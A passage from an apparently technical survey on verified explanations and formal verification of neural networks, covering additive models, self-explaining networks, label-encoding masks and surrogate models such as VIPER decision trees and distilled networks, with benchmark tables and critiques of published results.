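| Heart Disease | 29.1 vs 27.1 | 131 vs 2,766 | 18.9 vs 24.5 | 183 vs 921 |
| HELOC | 38.4 vs 72.0 | 910 vs 3,596 | 21.1 vs 55.2 | 710 vs 2,991 |

Strong sufficiency mainly saves time. It was faster on eight datasets but gave smaller explanations on only four. With separate groups, the explanations were smaller on all nine datasets, as the theory predicts, and the method was faster on seven. The reduction in size was tiny on Breast Cancer and California Housing and large on German Credit and HELOC.

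The greedy searches often ran out of time, which makes the explanation sizes harder to compare because the greedy averages may cover easier inputs. On the all-pairs Heart Disease model, greedy search in the listed order finished for 48 of 61 patients and the sensitivity-guided version for 11, while the new method finished for all 61. VeriX+, a more efficient general-purpose search, tests whole blocks of features at once. On Adult, its explanations were about as small as those from strong sufficiency (25.5% against 25.7%), but its median time was 332 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for strong sufficiency.

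For two datasets with eight features, Refaeli and colleagues could find the smallest possible explanations by trying every subset of features. These averaged 0.62 features on Diabetes and 1.26 on California Housing, compared with 0.82 and 1.57 under strong sufficiency. An average of 0.62 means that the smallest explanation was empty for at least 38% of the Diabetes patients. Larger radii avoid empty explanations but lead to longer ones. When the continuous features in Heart Disease could take any value in the range of the training data, the average explanation under strong sufficiency grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

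For one patient in the Heart Disease dataset, the model predicted no disease, and five features guaranteed that prediction: the type of chest pain, the resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of the ST segment and the thalassemia result. The sensitivity-guided greedy search returned eight features. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method proves this only for strongly sufficient explanations, so a smaller ordinary explanation might exist.

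### Monotonic, binarized and shallow networks

In a monotonic network, raising a feature can never lower the score. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient therefore takes a single run of the network, with every feature outside the set at its lowest allowed value, because that input gives the lowest score. A greedy search then needs one run per feature and no verifier.

Finding the smallest explanation remains difficult for monotonic models because their features can still interact. The score x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − 0.5 is monotonic, but ranking fails on it. Bassan and colleagues compare NAMs with the monotonic networks that El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks studied in 2023. They point out that checking sufficiency is harder for NAMs, but finding the smallest explanation is easier. A monotonic model suits a task where the direction of every effect is known, such as a credit score that should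 never rise with missed payments. It cannot represent a risk that is high at both very low and very high blood pressure.

Simplifying a network in other ways does not by itself make the smallest explanations tractable to find. The problem remains hard for binarized networks, as mentioned earlier, and Bassan and colleagues note that it also remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer, since one layer is enough to combine features. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) reported that even in networks with one hidden layer of only 10 to 20 neurons, finding the smallest explanations took far more computation than finding subset-minimal ones.

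### Which tasks suit additive models, and how accurate they are

NAMs suit tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, such as medical records and credit applications. They are a poor choice for images, because a model that scores every pixel separately cannot recognise edges or objects. Scoring pixels in groups of three or four would help only a little. None of the datasets in these experiments had more than 30 features.

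Refaeli and colleagues say their models with interactions are much more accurate than plain NAMs, but the gain was modest on the three datasets below. Sizes are average numbers of features.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Explanation size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Plain NAM | 86.19% | 1.22 | 5.8 |
| | All pairs | 88.86% | 1.57 | 71.9 |
| | Separate groups | 87.77% | 1.26 | 49.8 |
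| COMPAS | Plain NAM | 66.48% | 3.69 | 3.9 |
| | All pairs | 67.42% | 6.58 | 26.4 |
| | Separate groups | 67.99% | 2.56 | 40.4 |
| Heart Disease | Plain NAM | 85.25% | 2.85 | 1.1 |
| | All pairs | 85.25% | 3.79 | 130.5 |
| | Separate groups | 85.25% | 2.46 | 182.6 |

Adding interactions raised accuracy by 0 to 2.7 percentage points, but finding explanations took roughly 7 to 170 times as long. A plain NAM is therefore a sensible starting point, with interactions added only if they clearly improve accuracy on held-out data. If they do, separate groups look like the better option in most cases. Across the nine datasets, models with separate groups were at most 1.1 points less accurate than the all-pairs models, and sometimes more accurate. Their explanations are also the smallest in the ordinary sense.

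Higher orders soon become impractical. On Bike Sharing, raising the order from 2 to 4 improved accuracy from 91.63% to 92.95%. But the average time per explanation rose from about 4 minutes to 58, and the method finished within an hour or so for only 31.8% of the inputs.

There is little evidence on how additive models compare with unrestricted networks. Refaeli and colleagues trained an ordinary network on two small datasets, detected its most important interactions, and built an additive model from only those interactions. Accuracy fell from 75.32% to 72.73% on Diabetes and from 86.89% to 83.61% on Heart Disease. The test sets had 154 and 61 patients, so the drops correspond to four and two patients, too few to estimate the true loss of accuracy. The detected interactions formed groups of only three or four features, so the restriction to small groups may suit some real data.

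Accuracy figures from different papers can also be hard to reconcile. Bassan and colleagues report 94.92% for a plain NAM on CREDIT, which they describe as 1,000 loan records with 20 attributes. German Credit has the same dimensions and purpose, but Refaeli and colleagues' models reached only 72.5% on it. The datasets may differ, or the higher figure may not come from held-out data. Anyone considering a NAM should compare it with an unrestricted model trained on the same split.

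## Training a network to output its own reasons

Additive models make the smallest explanation provable by restricting how features can interact. Another approach leaves the architecture unrestricted and trains the network to output an explanation with each decision. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) presents a version called sufficient subset training. It produces explanations almost instantly, even for ImageNet photographs, but does not prove that they are sufficient.

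### How the training works

The network has two outputs, which share the hidden layers. The first, h₁(x), is the usual list of class scores. The second, h₂(x), gives each input feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features that reach 0.5 form the mask S. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the network on x to get a decision and a mask.
2. Keep the features in S as they are and give all the others new values z.
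3. Run the same network on this masked input and compare the two decisions.

The loss is

L = CE(h₁(x), t) + λ · CE(h₁(x_S ; z_S̄), c) + ξ · ‖h₂(x)‖₁

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, t is the true class and c is the class predicted in the first run. The first term rewards a correct decision. The second, the faithfulness loss, rewards an unchanged decision on the masked input. The third adds up the feature scores and so favours a small mask. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tried values of ξ from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ on images.

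The new values z can come from three sources:

- a fixed baseline, such as black pixels or the special mask token of a language model
- random sampling
- an attack, which uses ten gradient steps to look for values within ε that change the decision.

Each source trains the network for a different kind of sufficiency. Only the attack trains it for the kind that a verifier can prove, which must hold for every value within ε.

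The cut-off at 0.5 is a step function, so the faithfulness loss as written gives the feature scores no gradient unless the program replaces the step with a smoother function. The loss can still train the class scores to stay the same under whatever mask the network outputs. In one MNIST experiment consistent with this, the mask settled at 50% of the pixels as ξ approached zero, which Bassan and colleagues attribute to feature scores that had barely changed from their random initial values. A mask can therefore score well because the network has adapted to it, even if the mask does not contain the features that mattered most.

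### Why searching after training is hard

Post-hoc methods explain a network after it has been trained. They test the network on inputs that mix original and replaced features. These inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response can be misleading. Sufficient subset training includes such inputs while the network is being trained.

Finding the smallest explanation is also hard. Bassan and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete with a fixed baseline, NP^PP-hard with sampled values, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the guarantee must cover every allowed value. The last result extends Barceló and colleagues' theorem from binary to continuous inputs. For n features and any δ > 0, even finding an explanation within a factor of n^(1/2−δ) of the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for the full guarantee. With a fixed baseline or sampled values, finding one within a factor of n^(1−δ) is NP-hard.

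The proof of the approximation result for fixed baselines has a gap. It builds a network from a graph so that the smallest explanation consists of the vertices outside the largest clique, a group in which every pair is connected. The size of the largest clique is hard to approximate, but a simple algorithm finds a set of vertices that leaves a clique when removed and is at most twice the minimum size.

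The result is still true, and a different construction proves it. The construction starts with a logical formula with m variables and adds a very large number of dummy variables. The network outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every variable, including the dummies, is true. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros. At most m features are enough to keep the output at 1 if the formula can be satisfied, but the explanation needs every feature if it can't. Even a rough approximation would distinguish the two cases and so solve the satisfiability problem.

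These theorems concern the hardest networks. Sufficient subset training avoids the search by adjusting the network and its masks together, but it does not guarantee that the masks are the smallest possible.

### Results on images

Bassan and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They set the attack to ε = 0.12 for all three. They compared the masks with explanations from three post-hoc methods applied to ordinary networks: Anchors and SIS, which search for sufficient subsets by testing masked inputs, and a gradient search designed for images. They measured faithfulness as the share of test images on which the attack failed to change the decision while the mask was held fixed.

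| Data | Method | Size (% of input) | Faithfulness | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51% | 0.11 |
| | SIS | 2.35 | 98.08% | 4.34 |
| | Gradient search | 40.36 | 97.56% | 1.13 |
| | Sufficient subset training | 1.42 | 99.28% | 0.000001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.88 | 86.47% | 0.8 |
| | SIS | 0.87 | 84.64% | 195 |
| | Gradient search | 60.70 | 92.41% | 14.6 |
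| | Sufficient subset training | 12.99 | 90.43% | 0.00001 |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.29 | 88.94% | 119 |
| | SIS | 0.15 | 77.32% | 262 |
| | Gradient search | 78.97 | 90.92% | 267 |
| | Sufficient subset training | 0.46 | 80.88% | 0.0001 |

The trained masks were both the smallest and the most faithful only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SIS produced smaller but less faithful masks, and gradient search produced more faithful masks that covered most of the image. The clear advantage of the trained masks is that they are faster to produce, though training the network took about four to seven times as long as ordinary training. Clean accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

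The MNIST mask contains about 11 of the 784 pixels, but the decision can still depend on the others, because the attack can change each of them by only 0.12 and the whole digit remains visible. When Bassan and colleagues turned the other pixels black, the network kept its decision on only 11.82% of the images, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Training with black pixels from the start gave masks that covered 23.69% of the image and kept the decision on 96.52% of images, compared with 46.1% for the best post-hoc method, but clean accuracy fell by 1.26 points.

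### Results on text and business records

The language experiments used BERT, a pre-trained language model, to classify film reviews (IMDB) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Each pair of figures is the mask size followed by the faithfulness.

| Method | IMDB, mask token | IMDB, random words | SNLI, mask token | SNLI, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12%, 39.6% | 1.12%, 89.1% | 10%, 40.24% | 10%, 35.24% |
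| SIS | 22.57%, 97.89% | 22.57%, 88.97% | 12.74%, 49.29% | 12.74%, 44.84% |
| Sufficient subset training | 28.96%, 98.05% | 49.7%, 95.67% | 39%, 95.88% | 53.69%, 95.35% |

Accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. On SNLI, the trained masks were far more faithful than the post-hoc ones, but also three to five times as large. On IMDB with the mask token, SIS did about as well, so the only real gain was speed. The trained masks took about a thousandth of a second per review, while SIS took 15 seconds. With random words instead of the mask token, the trained masks covered about half of the text, just as the MNIST masks covered about half of the image when the size term had no effect. Many of these text masks may therefore be close to an arbitrary half of the words.

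In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), Bassan, Gur and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks that predict the next step of a business case, such as a loan application. They tested whether each mask was sufficient by sampling the other features at random. They also compared the method with Anchors on the first 200 test cases, with a limit of 600 seconds, and counted timeouts as failures in their table.

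| Records | Accuracy, standard → self-explaining | Sufficient, Anchors | Sufficient, self-explaining | Features chosen by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT helpdesk | 66.9% → 79.9% | 15.7% | 41.4% | 1.1 |
| Loan applications | 77.9% → 77.1% | 4.2% | 63.5% | 29.0 |
| IT incidents | 69.2% → 70.9% | 2.2% | 48.0% | 2.1 |
| Loan offers | 75.5% → 71.8% | 8.8% | 67.4% | 1.2 |

The last column leaves out the event numbers, which the method always includes in the explanation. They made up 123 of the 125 features in an average IT-incident explanation. On three of the four datasets, the network itself added only one or two features, and about a third to three fifths of the explanations failed the test. Weakening the size term raised the share of sufficient explanations to between 61% and 81%, but it enlarged the masks on three datasets and reduced accuracy somewhat. The self-explaining networks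 do much better than Anchors on this measure, but their explanations are still too unreliable to trust without checking each one.

### Why a high score is not a proof

A failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists, and the attack in the image experiments was probably weak. SIS left more than 99% of a CIFAR-10 image free to change, yet the attack failed to change the ordinary network's decision on 84.64% of images. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing each by 0.12 gives a change of Euclidean length up to 6.6. Chiron and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.3% accuracy with changes of length 0.5. A stronger attack would very likely have lowered all the CIFAR-10 scores, including those of the trained masks.

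The same post-hoc methods score much lower when a verifier checks their explanations. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues could prove only 25% of Anchors explanations and 22% of SIS explanations sufficient on MNIST, and 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10. The networks were different, and a failed proof doesn't always mean that a counterexample exists, but the contrast with scores of 85% to 98% shows how much the results depend on the test.

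### Checking a mask with one query

Sufficiency with a fixed baseline can be checked exactly by running the network once more. If the values are sampled instead, statistics can give a bound. For example, if 1,000 independent samples all leave the decision unchanged, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of all samples would too.

A single verification query checks the full guarantee by holding the features in S fixed and letting all the others change by up to ε. The mask stays the same during the check, so the query involves only h₁. If the verifier runs out of time, the mask remains unproven.

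If the check fails, an engineer could add features in order of their h₂ scores. A binary search, like the one for additive models, would need only about ten queries for 784 pixels, provided the verifier can complete them. Xiao and colleagues found that training against attacks does not by itself make a network easy to verify. A ResNet-50 with almost every pixel free is probably far beyond current tools. Adding a stability penalty may help, as may computing the faithfulness loss from interval bounds so that training lowers the bound the verifier will check.

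A mask that has been proven sufficient may still contain features it doesn't need. Bassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 masks ranged from 7.2% to 19.7% of the image when only the step size of the training attack changed, while faithfulness stayed near 90%. To prove that a mask is subset-minimal, the verifier has to drop each feature in turn and find a counterexample every time. For a sufficient MNIST mask of 11 pixels, this takes 11 more queries, compared with 784 for a greedy search from scratch.

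On large networks, those counterexamples are hard to find. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) ran the ordinary greedy search on networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query, and found none in hours of searching per image. They found some by letting unresolved features vary along with the feature being tested, but such a counterexample doesn't prove that the tested feature is necessary. In their nine-feature example, the ordinary search dropped the eighth feature, while the new search found a counterexample for it because the unresolved seventh feature could also change. It would be even harder to prove that no smaller explanation exists.

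### When the mask carries the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection to methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks features and a predictor that sees only those features. One such method, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded it in its choice of pixel, as it could by always picking pixel 300 for a three. Jethani and colleagues proved that such a code is optimal when selecting more features is penalised, provided that the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

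A mask can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. The explanation shows only a when c = 1 and only b otherwise. The value of a alone predicts the label 70% of the time. Someone who also knows that the method chose to show a can infer that c = 1 and predict the label correctly 90% of the time. Puli and colleagues say that an explanation encodes the label when the choice of features gives information about the label beyond what their values give.

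To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. These masks do not depend on the image, so the predictor cannot learn a code from them. L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% with its own predictor to 11.4% with EVAL-X. Their method, REAL-X, trains its selector using a predictor trained the same way as EVAL-X. Its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

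Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X can score an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode, and proposed STRIPE-X, a score that ranks the two correctly. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X for ten-word explanations of film reviews, chosen using only the model's predicted labels. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found leakage in post-hoc methods that compute an explanation for one given class, but not in those that use the predicted probabilities of all classes.

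Sufficient subset training only partly answers the objection. The network's decision comes from the full input, so the user never depends on a code. But the same network produces the mask and classifies the masked input, and a code can lower the faithfulness loss as much as an informative set of features can. With a fixed mask token, the network can detect which words were kept. On SNLI, masks trained this way preserved the decision in 95.88% of cases, but in only 44.81% when random words replaced the mask token. A code would explain this drop, but so would a change in meaning caused by the random words. Replacing the masked features with random or adversarial values makes the mask harder to detect, but if those values stay within a small ε of the originals, most of the evidence remains and the network needs neither a code nor an informative mask. Bassan and colleagues scored each mask with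 the network that produced it, so their scores cannot reveal a code.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes a stronger defence, which also trains the classifier against a second mask-maker whose masks are chosen to mislead it. If pixel 300 meant "three", the second mask-maker could reveal pixel 300 in a picture of a seven, so the classifier learns not to rely on such codes. The method gives a lower bound on how informative the selected features are, but the bound becomes very loose for very small masks, which a size penalty favours.

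A proof of sufficiency over the full range of pixel values would also rule out the simple code. If a black pixel 300 guaranteed the decision "three", the network would have to classify every image with that pixel black as a three. A proof limited to a small ε covers only images close to the original, so it cannot rule out the code.

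## Verifying a simpler stand-in for the network

Some networks are too hard for any verifier, however carefully engineers train them. An alternative is to verify a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, such as a decision tree, a smaller network or a logical structure. The value of the proof depends on which of the two models is deployed and on whether anyone has proved how closely they match.

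### Which system the proof covers

An engineer can deploy the surrogate instead of the network. The proof then covers the system in use, but that system may perform worse than the network.

An engineer can also keep using the network and treat the proof about the stand-in as evidence about the network. This proves nothing about the network without a proven limit on how much the two models differ, much as a good test result proves nothing about untested inputs.

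A sound abstraction closes this gap. For each input, it gives a range of outputs that always includes the network's output. If every output in that range is safe, the network's output is safe too.

| Use of the surrogate | Proved about the surrogate | Proved about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the network | The property | Nothing, but the network is no longer in use |
| Evidence about the network | The property | Nothing, unless someone also proves a bound on the difference |
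| Sound abstraction | The property, and that its outputs include the network's | The property |

### When a proof carries over

Let f(x) be the network's score and s(x) the surrogate's, where a positive score means that the property holds. The score could be the lead of the correct class over a rival. Suppose that for every x in a region R,

s(x) ≥ m and |f(x) − s(x)| ≤ d.

Then f(x) ≥ s(x) − d ≥ m − d, so the property holds for the network whenever d is less than m. With m = 0.8 and d = 0.3, the network's lead is at least 0.5. With d = 0.9, the lower bound is −0.1, which doesn't prove the property. If 0.3 limits the difference in each class score instead of the lead, the lead can differ by up to 0.6, and the guaranteed lead drops to 0.2.

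Most papers report fidelity instead of d. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the network make the same decision, and even a perfect value gives no bound on d. Suppose that inputs lie between 0 and 1 and

f(x) = s(x) − 100,000 · max(0, 0.00001 − |x − 0.3|).

A network can match its surrogate everywhere except on an interval of width 0.00002, where the network's score drops by up to 1. A few ReLUs are enough to build this dip. A test on 1,000 random inputs misses the interval 98% of the time and so shows perfect agreement. If the surrogate's score is 0.8 everywhere, the network's score falls to −0.2 inside the interval. A fidelity of 99% is weaker evidence than perfect agreement, because the models already disagree on some of the tested inputs.

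Proving the bound d can be as hard as verifying the network directly. Suppose we want to know whether f(x) ≥ t throughout R, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound U on f. The constant (t + U)/2 is a surrogate that is trivial to verify. The network stays within (U − t)/2 of this constant exactly when f(x) ≥ t everywhere in R. A program that could always bound the difference quickly could therefore answer every such verification query quickly.

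The effort can still be worthwhile if one proof of d serves many later queries. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves such bounds for networks that imitate a known function. The method divides the region into boxes and replaces the function on each box with a linear approximation and a proven limit on its error. A verifier then searches for an input where the network might differ too much from the function. If the input it finds is not a real violation, the method splits the box and tries again. The paper also applies the method to network compression, where a small network stands in for a larger one.

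Testing can also give a bound on d if both models have known Lipschitz constants K_f and K_s. If every input in R lies within r of a tested one, d is at most the largest difference found plus (K_f + K_s) · r. With constants of 2 and 1 and 100 evenly spaced tests between 0 and 1, the extra term is 0.015. The same spacing over ten input variables would need 10²⁰ tests. The bound also can't be used with a decision tree, which has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps.

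Controllers raise a further problem, because each action affects the next input. As *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out, robustness to input changes is then not enough, and the verifier has to reason about behaviour over time. When the surrogate N imitates the system's motion, Mathiesen and colleagues' bound ε can go into every step:

xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ) + e, for every e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.

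The paths this allows include every path of the original system. The errors may stay small or grow quickly. With ε = 0.1 and N(x) = 0.5x, the original never drifts more than 0.2 from the surrogate's path. With N(x) = 2x, the drift can reach 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 in the first four steps.

### Decision trees that imitate a controller

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that copies a network's policy into a decision tree. The tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which usually holds a single action. Each leaf covers a box of states, so the verifier does not need to split neurons.

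VIPER uses the network's estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then letting the network choose every later action. V(s) is the same total when the network also chooses the first action.

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
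3. Draw a training sample from all the data, picking each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the reward that the worst action would lose.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 1 runs the tree because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never reaches, and the tree needs labels for those states too. The weights in step 3 make the tree more accurate in states where a mistake does a lot of harm. On Atari Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967.

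Bastani and colleagues also proved a bound on the reward lost in imitation. The bound applies only to learners with a convex loss, so it does not cover the decision trees that VIPER trains.

They also show that the policy with higher fidelity can earn less reward. In one version of their example, a player starts in the middle of a corridor. The network walks left for 98 steps, then turns down and collects a reward of 300. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network in 99 of the 100 states it visits, but misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right agrees in only one state of 100 but earns more than 299.

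The table shows what each tree kept of the network's reward and what the verifier established.

| Task | Tree nodes | Reward, network → tree | Proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 → 21 | The action stays the same within a radius of 0.5 to 2.8 around five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 → 250 | After a repair, it never misses the ball |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 → 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps, with simplified physics |
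| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,189 → 4,014 | Nothing |

The loss of reward was zero on the simple tasks and about 4% on the hardest one. Each radius for Atari Pong took less than 3 seconds to compute. Reluplex, applied to a separate network for the same game, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The toy Pong tree had played 50 perfect games before a solver found a failure. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one node to the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle also worked. With either fix, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum. This proof does not cover the original network. The network did not fail on the tree's counterexample,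 but nobody knew whether it failed on others.

In a version of cart-pole where the pole should settle upright, the network and the tree extracted from it both earned full reward, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues had to extract a new tree from a conventional controller. They then proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the upright position.

### Training the tree directly

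If the tree will replace the network, the network may be unnecessary. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts from trees trained directly by reinforcement learning and uses the verifier's results to repair them. The verifier takes the box of starting states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, and moves each piece forward one step using its leaf's action, repeating this for up to 200 steps. If a piece leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back several steps and starts half of the new training episodes there.

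On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Two rounds of repair achieved as much as ten rounds of extra training without the counterexamples. On a task where a car must climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 VESPA runs produced a tree that provably reached the goal from every starting position.

König and colleagues found that high reward was a poor guide to verified safety. No cart-pole tree with near-maximal reward passed verification for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. But their bounds overestimate the set of reachable states, so a failed proof doesn't always mean the tree would drop the pole.

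Trees that are easy to verify may still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can't work through the decisions of a deep VIPER tree by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify extracted trees one edit at a time and keep an edit only if the policy is not meaningfully worse in a statistical test. An engineer would have to verify the simplified tree again, since the test only concerns average reward.

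### A tree as evidence about a network in service

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used decision trees to assess neural networks but left the networks in control. In their simulation, five drones exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes per drone and a fidelity of 97.9%. That fidelity depended on hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used the raw observations reached only 78.2%.

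Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in systems with random behaviour. Sixteen of 18 properties held, including all five safety properties. The computed chance of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. But they analysed the drones in pairs and replaced the others with random behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. They accept that this does not guarantee an upper bound, so the 0.3% is not strictly proved even for the trees.

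They also derived a worst-case bound for the network. If the tree and the network disagree with probability δ at each of H steps, they behave identically for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − Hδ. The network's collision probability is then at most

p + Hδ = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

where p is the tree's collision probability. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless. Keeping it below 1% would take a fidelity of at least 99.9965%.

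Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with PRISM's:

| Event | Trees (PRISM) | Networks (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Safe separation throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures match well, but this evidence comes from simulating the networks, which doesn't require a tree. It also covers only the random starting positions used in the simulation.

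Farooq and Iqbal say the safety figures match better than the others because only 7% of the disagreements occurred close to another drone. But safety depends on how often the models disagree when drones are close. Disagreements at close range make up about 0.15% of all decisions, so if drones are that close in only 1% of the data, the trees and networks disagree in about 15% of the most dangerous situations.

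Their error analysis for seven drones also contains a mistake. It allows up to 1.68 percentage points of extra error on a collision estimate of 0.41%, so the total could reach about 2.1%, but they describe it as well below the 1% limit.

Checking the tree against the network leaf by leaf would make the argument stronger. For each leaf, a verifier can check whether the network picks the leaf's action everywhere in the leaf's box. Some leaves will fail, because a tree with axis-aligned thresholds can't exactly reproduce a slanted boundary such as x₁ + x₂ = 1. In those boxes, the safety check could allow every action that the network might take. If the system is still safe, the proof covers the network too. This takes one network query per leaf, or about 1,800 per drone for trees of this size. When a single agent has a manageable number of states, the tool COOL-MC can build the model by querying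 the network directly, without a surrogate.

### Distilling into a network that a verifier accepts

The surrogate can also be a smaller network. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool for building one. The engineer chooses which layers to drop, which to shrink, and where to remove the skip connections that some verifiers can't handle. R4V then uses distillation, which trains the new network (the student) to match the outputs of the original (the teacher). Shriver and colleagues don't require the two networks to be equivalent, and they intend the student to replace the teacher.

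They tested R4V on DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that computes a steering angle from a camera image. Each of the ten properties required the angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded one when every pixel could change by up to 2 brightness levels. The verifier, Neurify, took more than five hours per property on the original network and returned "unknown" every time. The table shows some of the students, with error measured as the mean squared difference from the original's steering angle.

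| Layers dropped | Neurons | Error | Result on the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | All proved, just under 3 hours each |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 settled, 3 unknown, 1 timeout |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | All proved, under 3 hours each |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | All proved in seconds |

Dropping two fully connected layers removed less than 2% of the neurons but made every property provable. The student without two convolutional layers was smaller, but Neurify couldn't settle four of its properties. It therefore makes sense to train several students. Each took about 11 hours to train.

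A proof means little without a measure of performance, as with the nearly constant networks in Tsay's experiments. The 11-neuron student passed all ten tests but steered very differently from the original. Neurify proved nothing about the original, so these results don't show whether the original has the properties.

The second test network, DroNet, steers a drone and has about 475,000 neurons. The verifier Planet couldn't settle any of the network's 20 properties within a day. After Shriver and colleagues removed most of the layers and shrank the input image from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10, Planet settled three. Shrinking the image also changed the properties being checked, because slightly altering each of 100 coarse pixels is not the same as slightly altering each of 40,000 fine ones. A guarantee about the student would therefore cover different inputs from the teacher's, even if the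 two networks matched perfectly on the test images.

A student's form can limit it as much as its size can. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) examines students made of two-input logic gates, like the networks that Kresse and colleagues verified. These students have to approximate a teacher's continuous weights with discrete operations and sparse wiring.

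### Learning an exact copy by asking questions

A surrogate can match a binarized network exactly, because such a network with binary inputs computes a logical function. One method, published in 2019, learns an ordered decision diagram, the kind of flowchart described earlier, without analysing the network's neurons one by one:

1. Build a small diagram from the network's answers on a few inputs.
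2. Ask a SAT solver for an allowed input on which the diagram and the network disagree.
3. If there is one, run the network on variations of it to find two cases that the diagram wrongly treats as the same. Separate them with a new node and return to step 2.
4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, stop.

For example, the neuron from the section on binarized networks outputs 1 when at least two of a, ¬b and c are true. If the first diagram tests only a and returns its value, the solver can find the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, where the diagram gives 1 and the neuron gives 0. Changing b to 0 makes the neuron output 1, so its output still depends on b when a is 1. The diagram therefore needs a node for b on that branch.

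The finished diagram matches the network exactly on the chosen region, so d is zero and anything proved about the diagram there also holds for the network. Researchers can also use the diagram to count the counterexamples and see what they have in common. If the process stops early, the diagram is only an approximation with no bound on its error.

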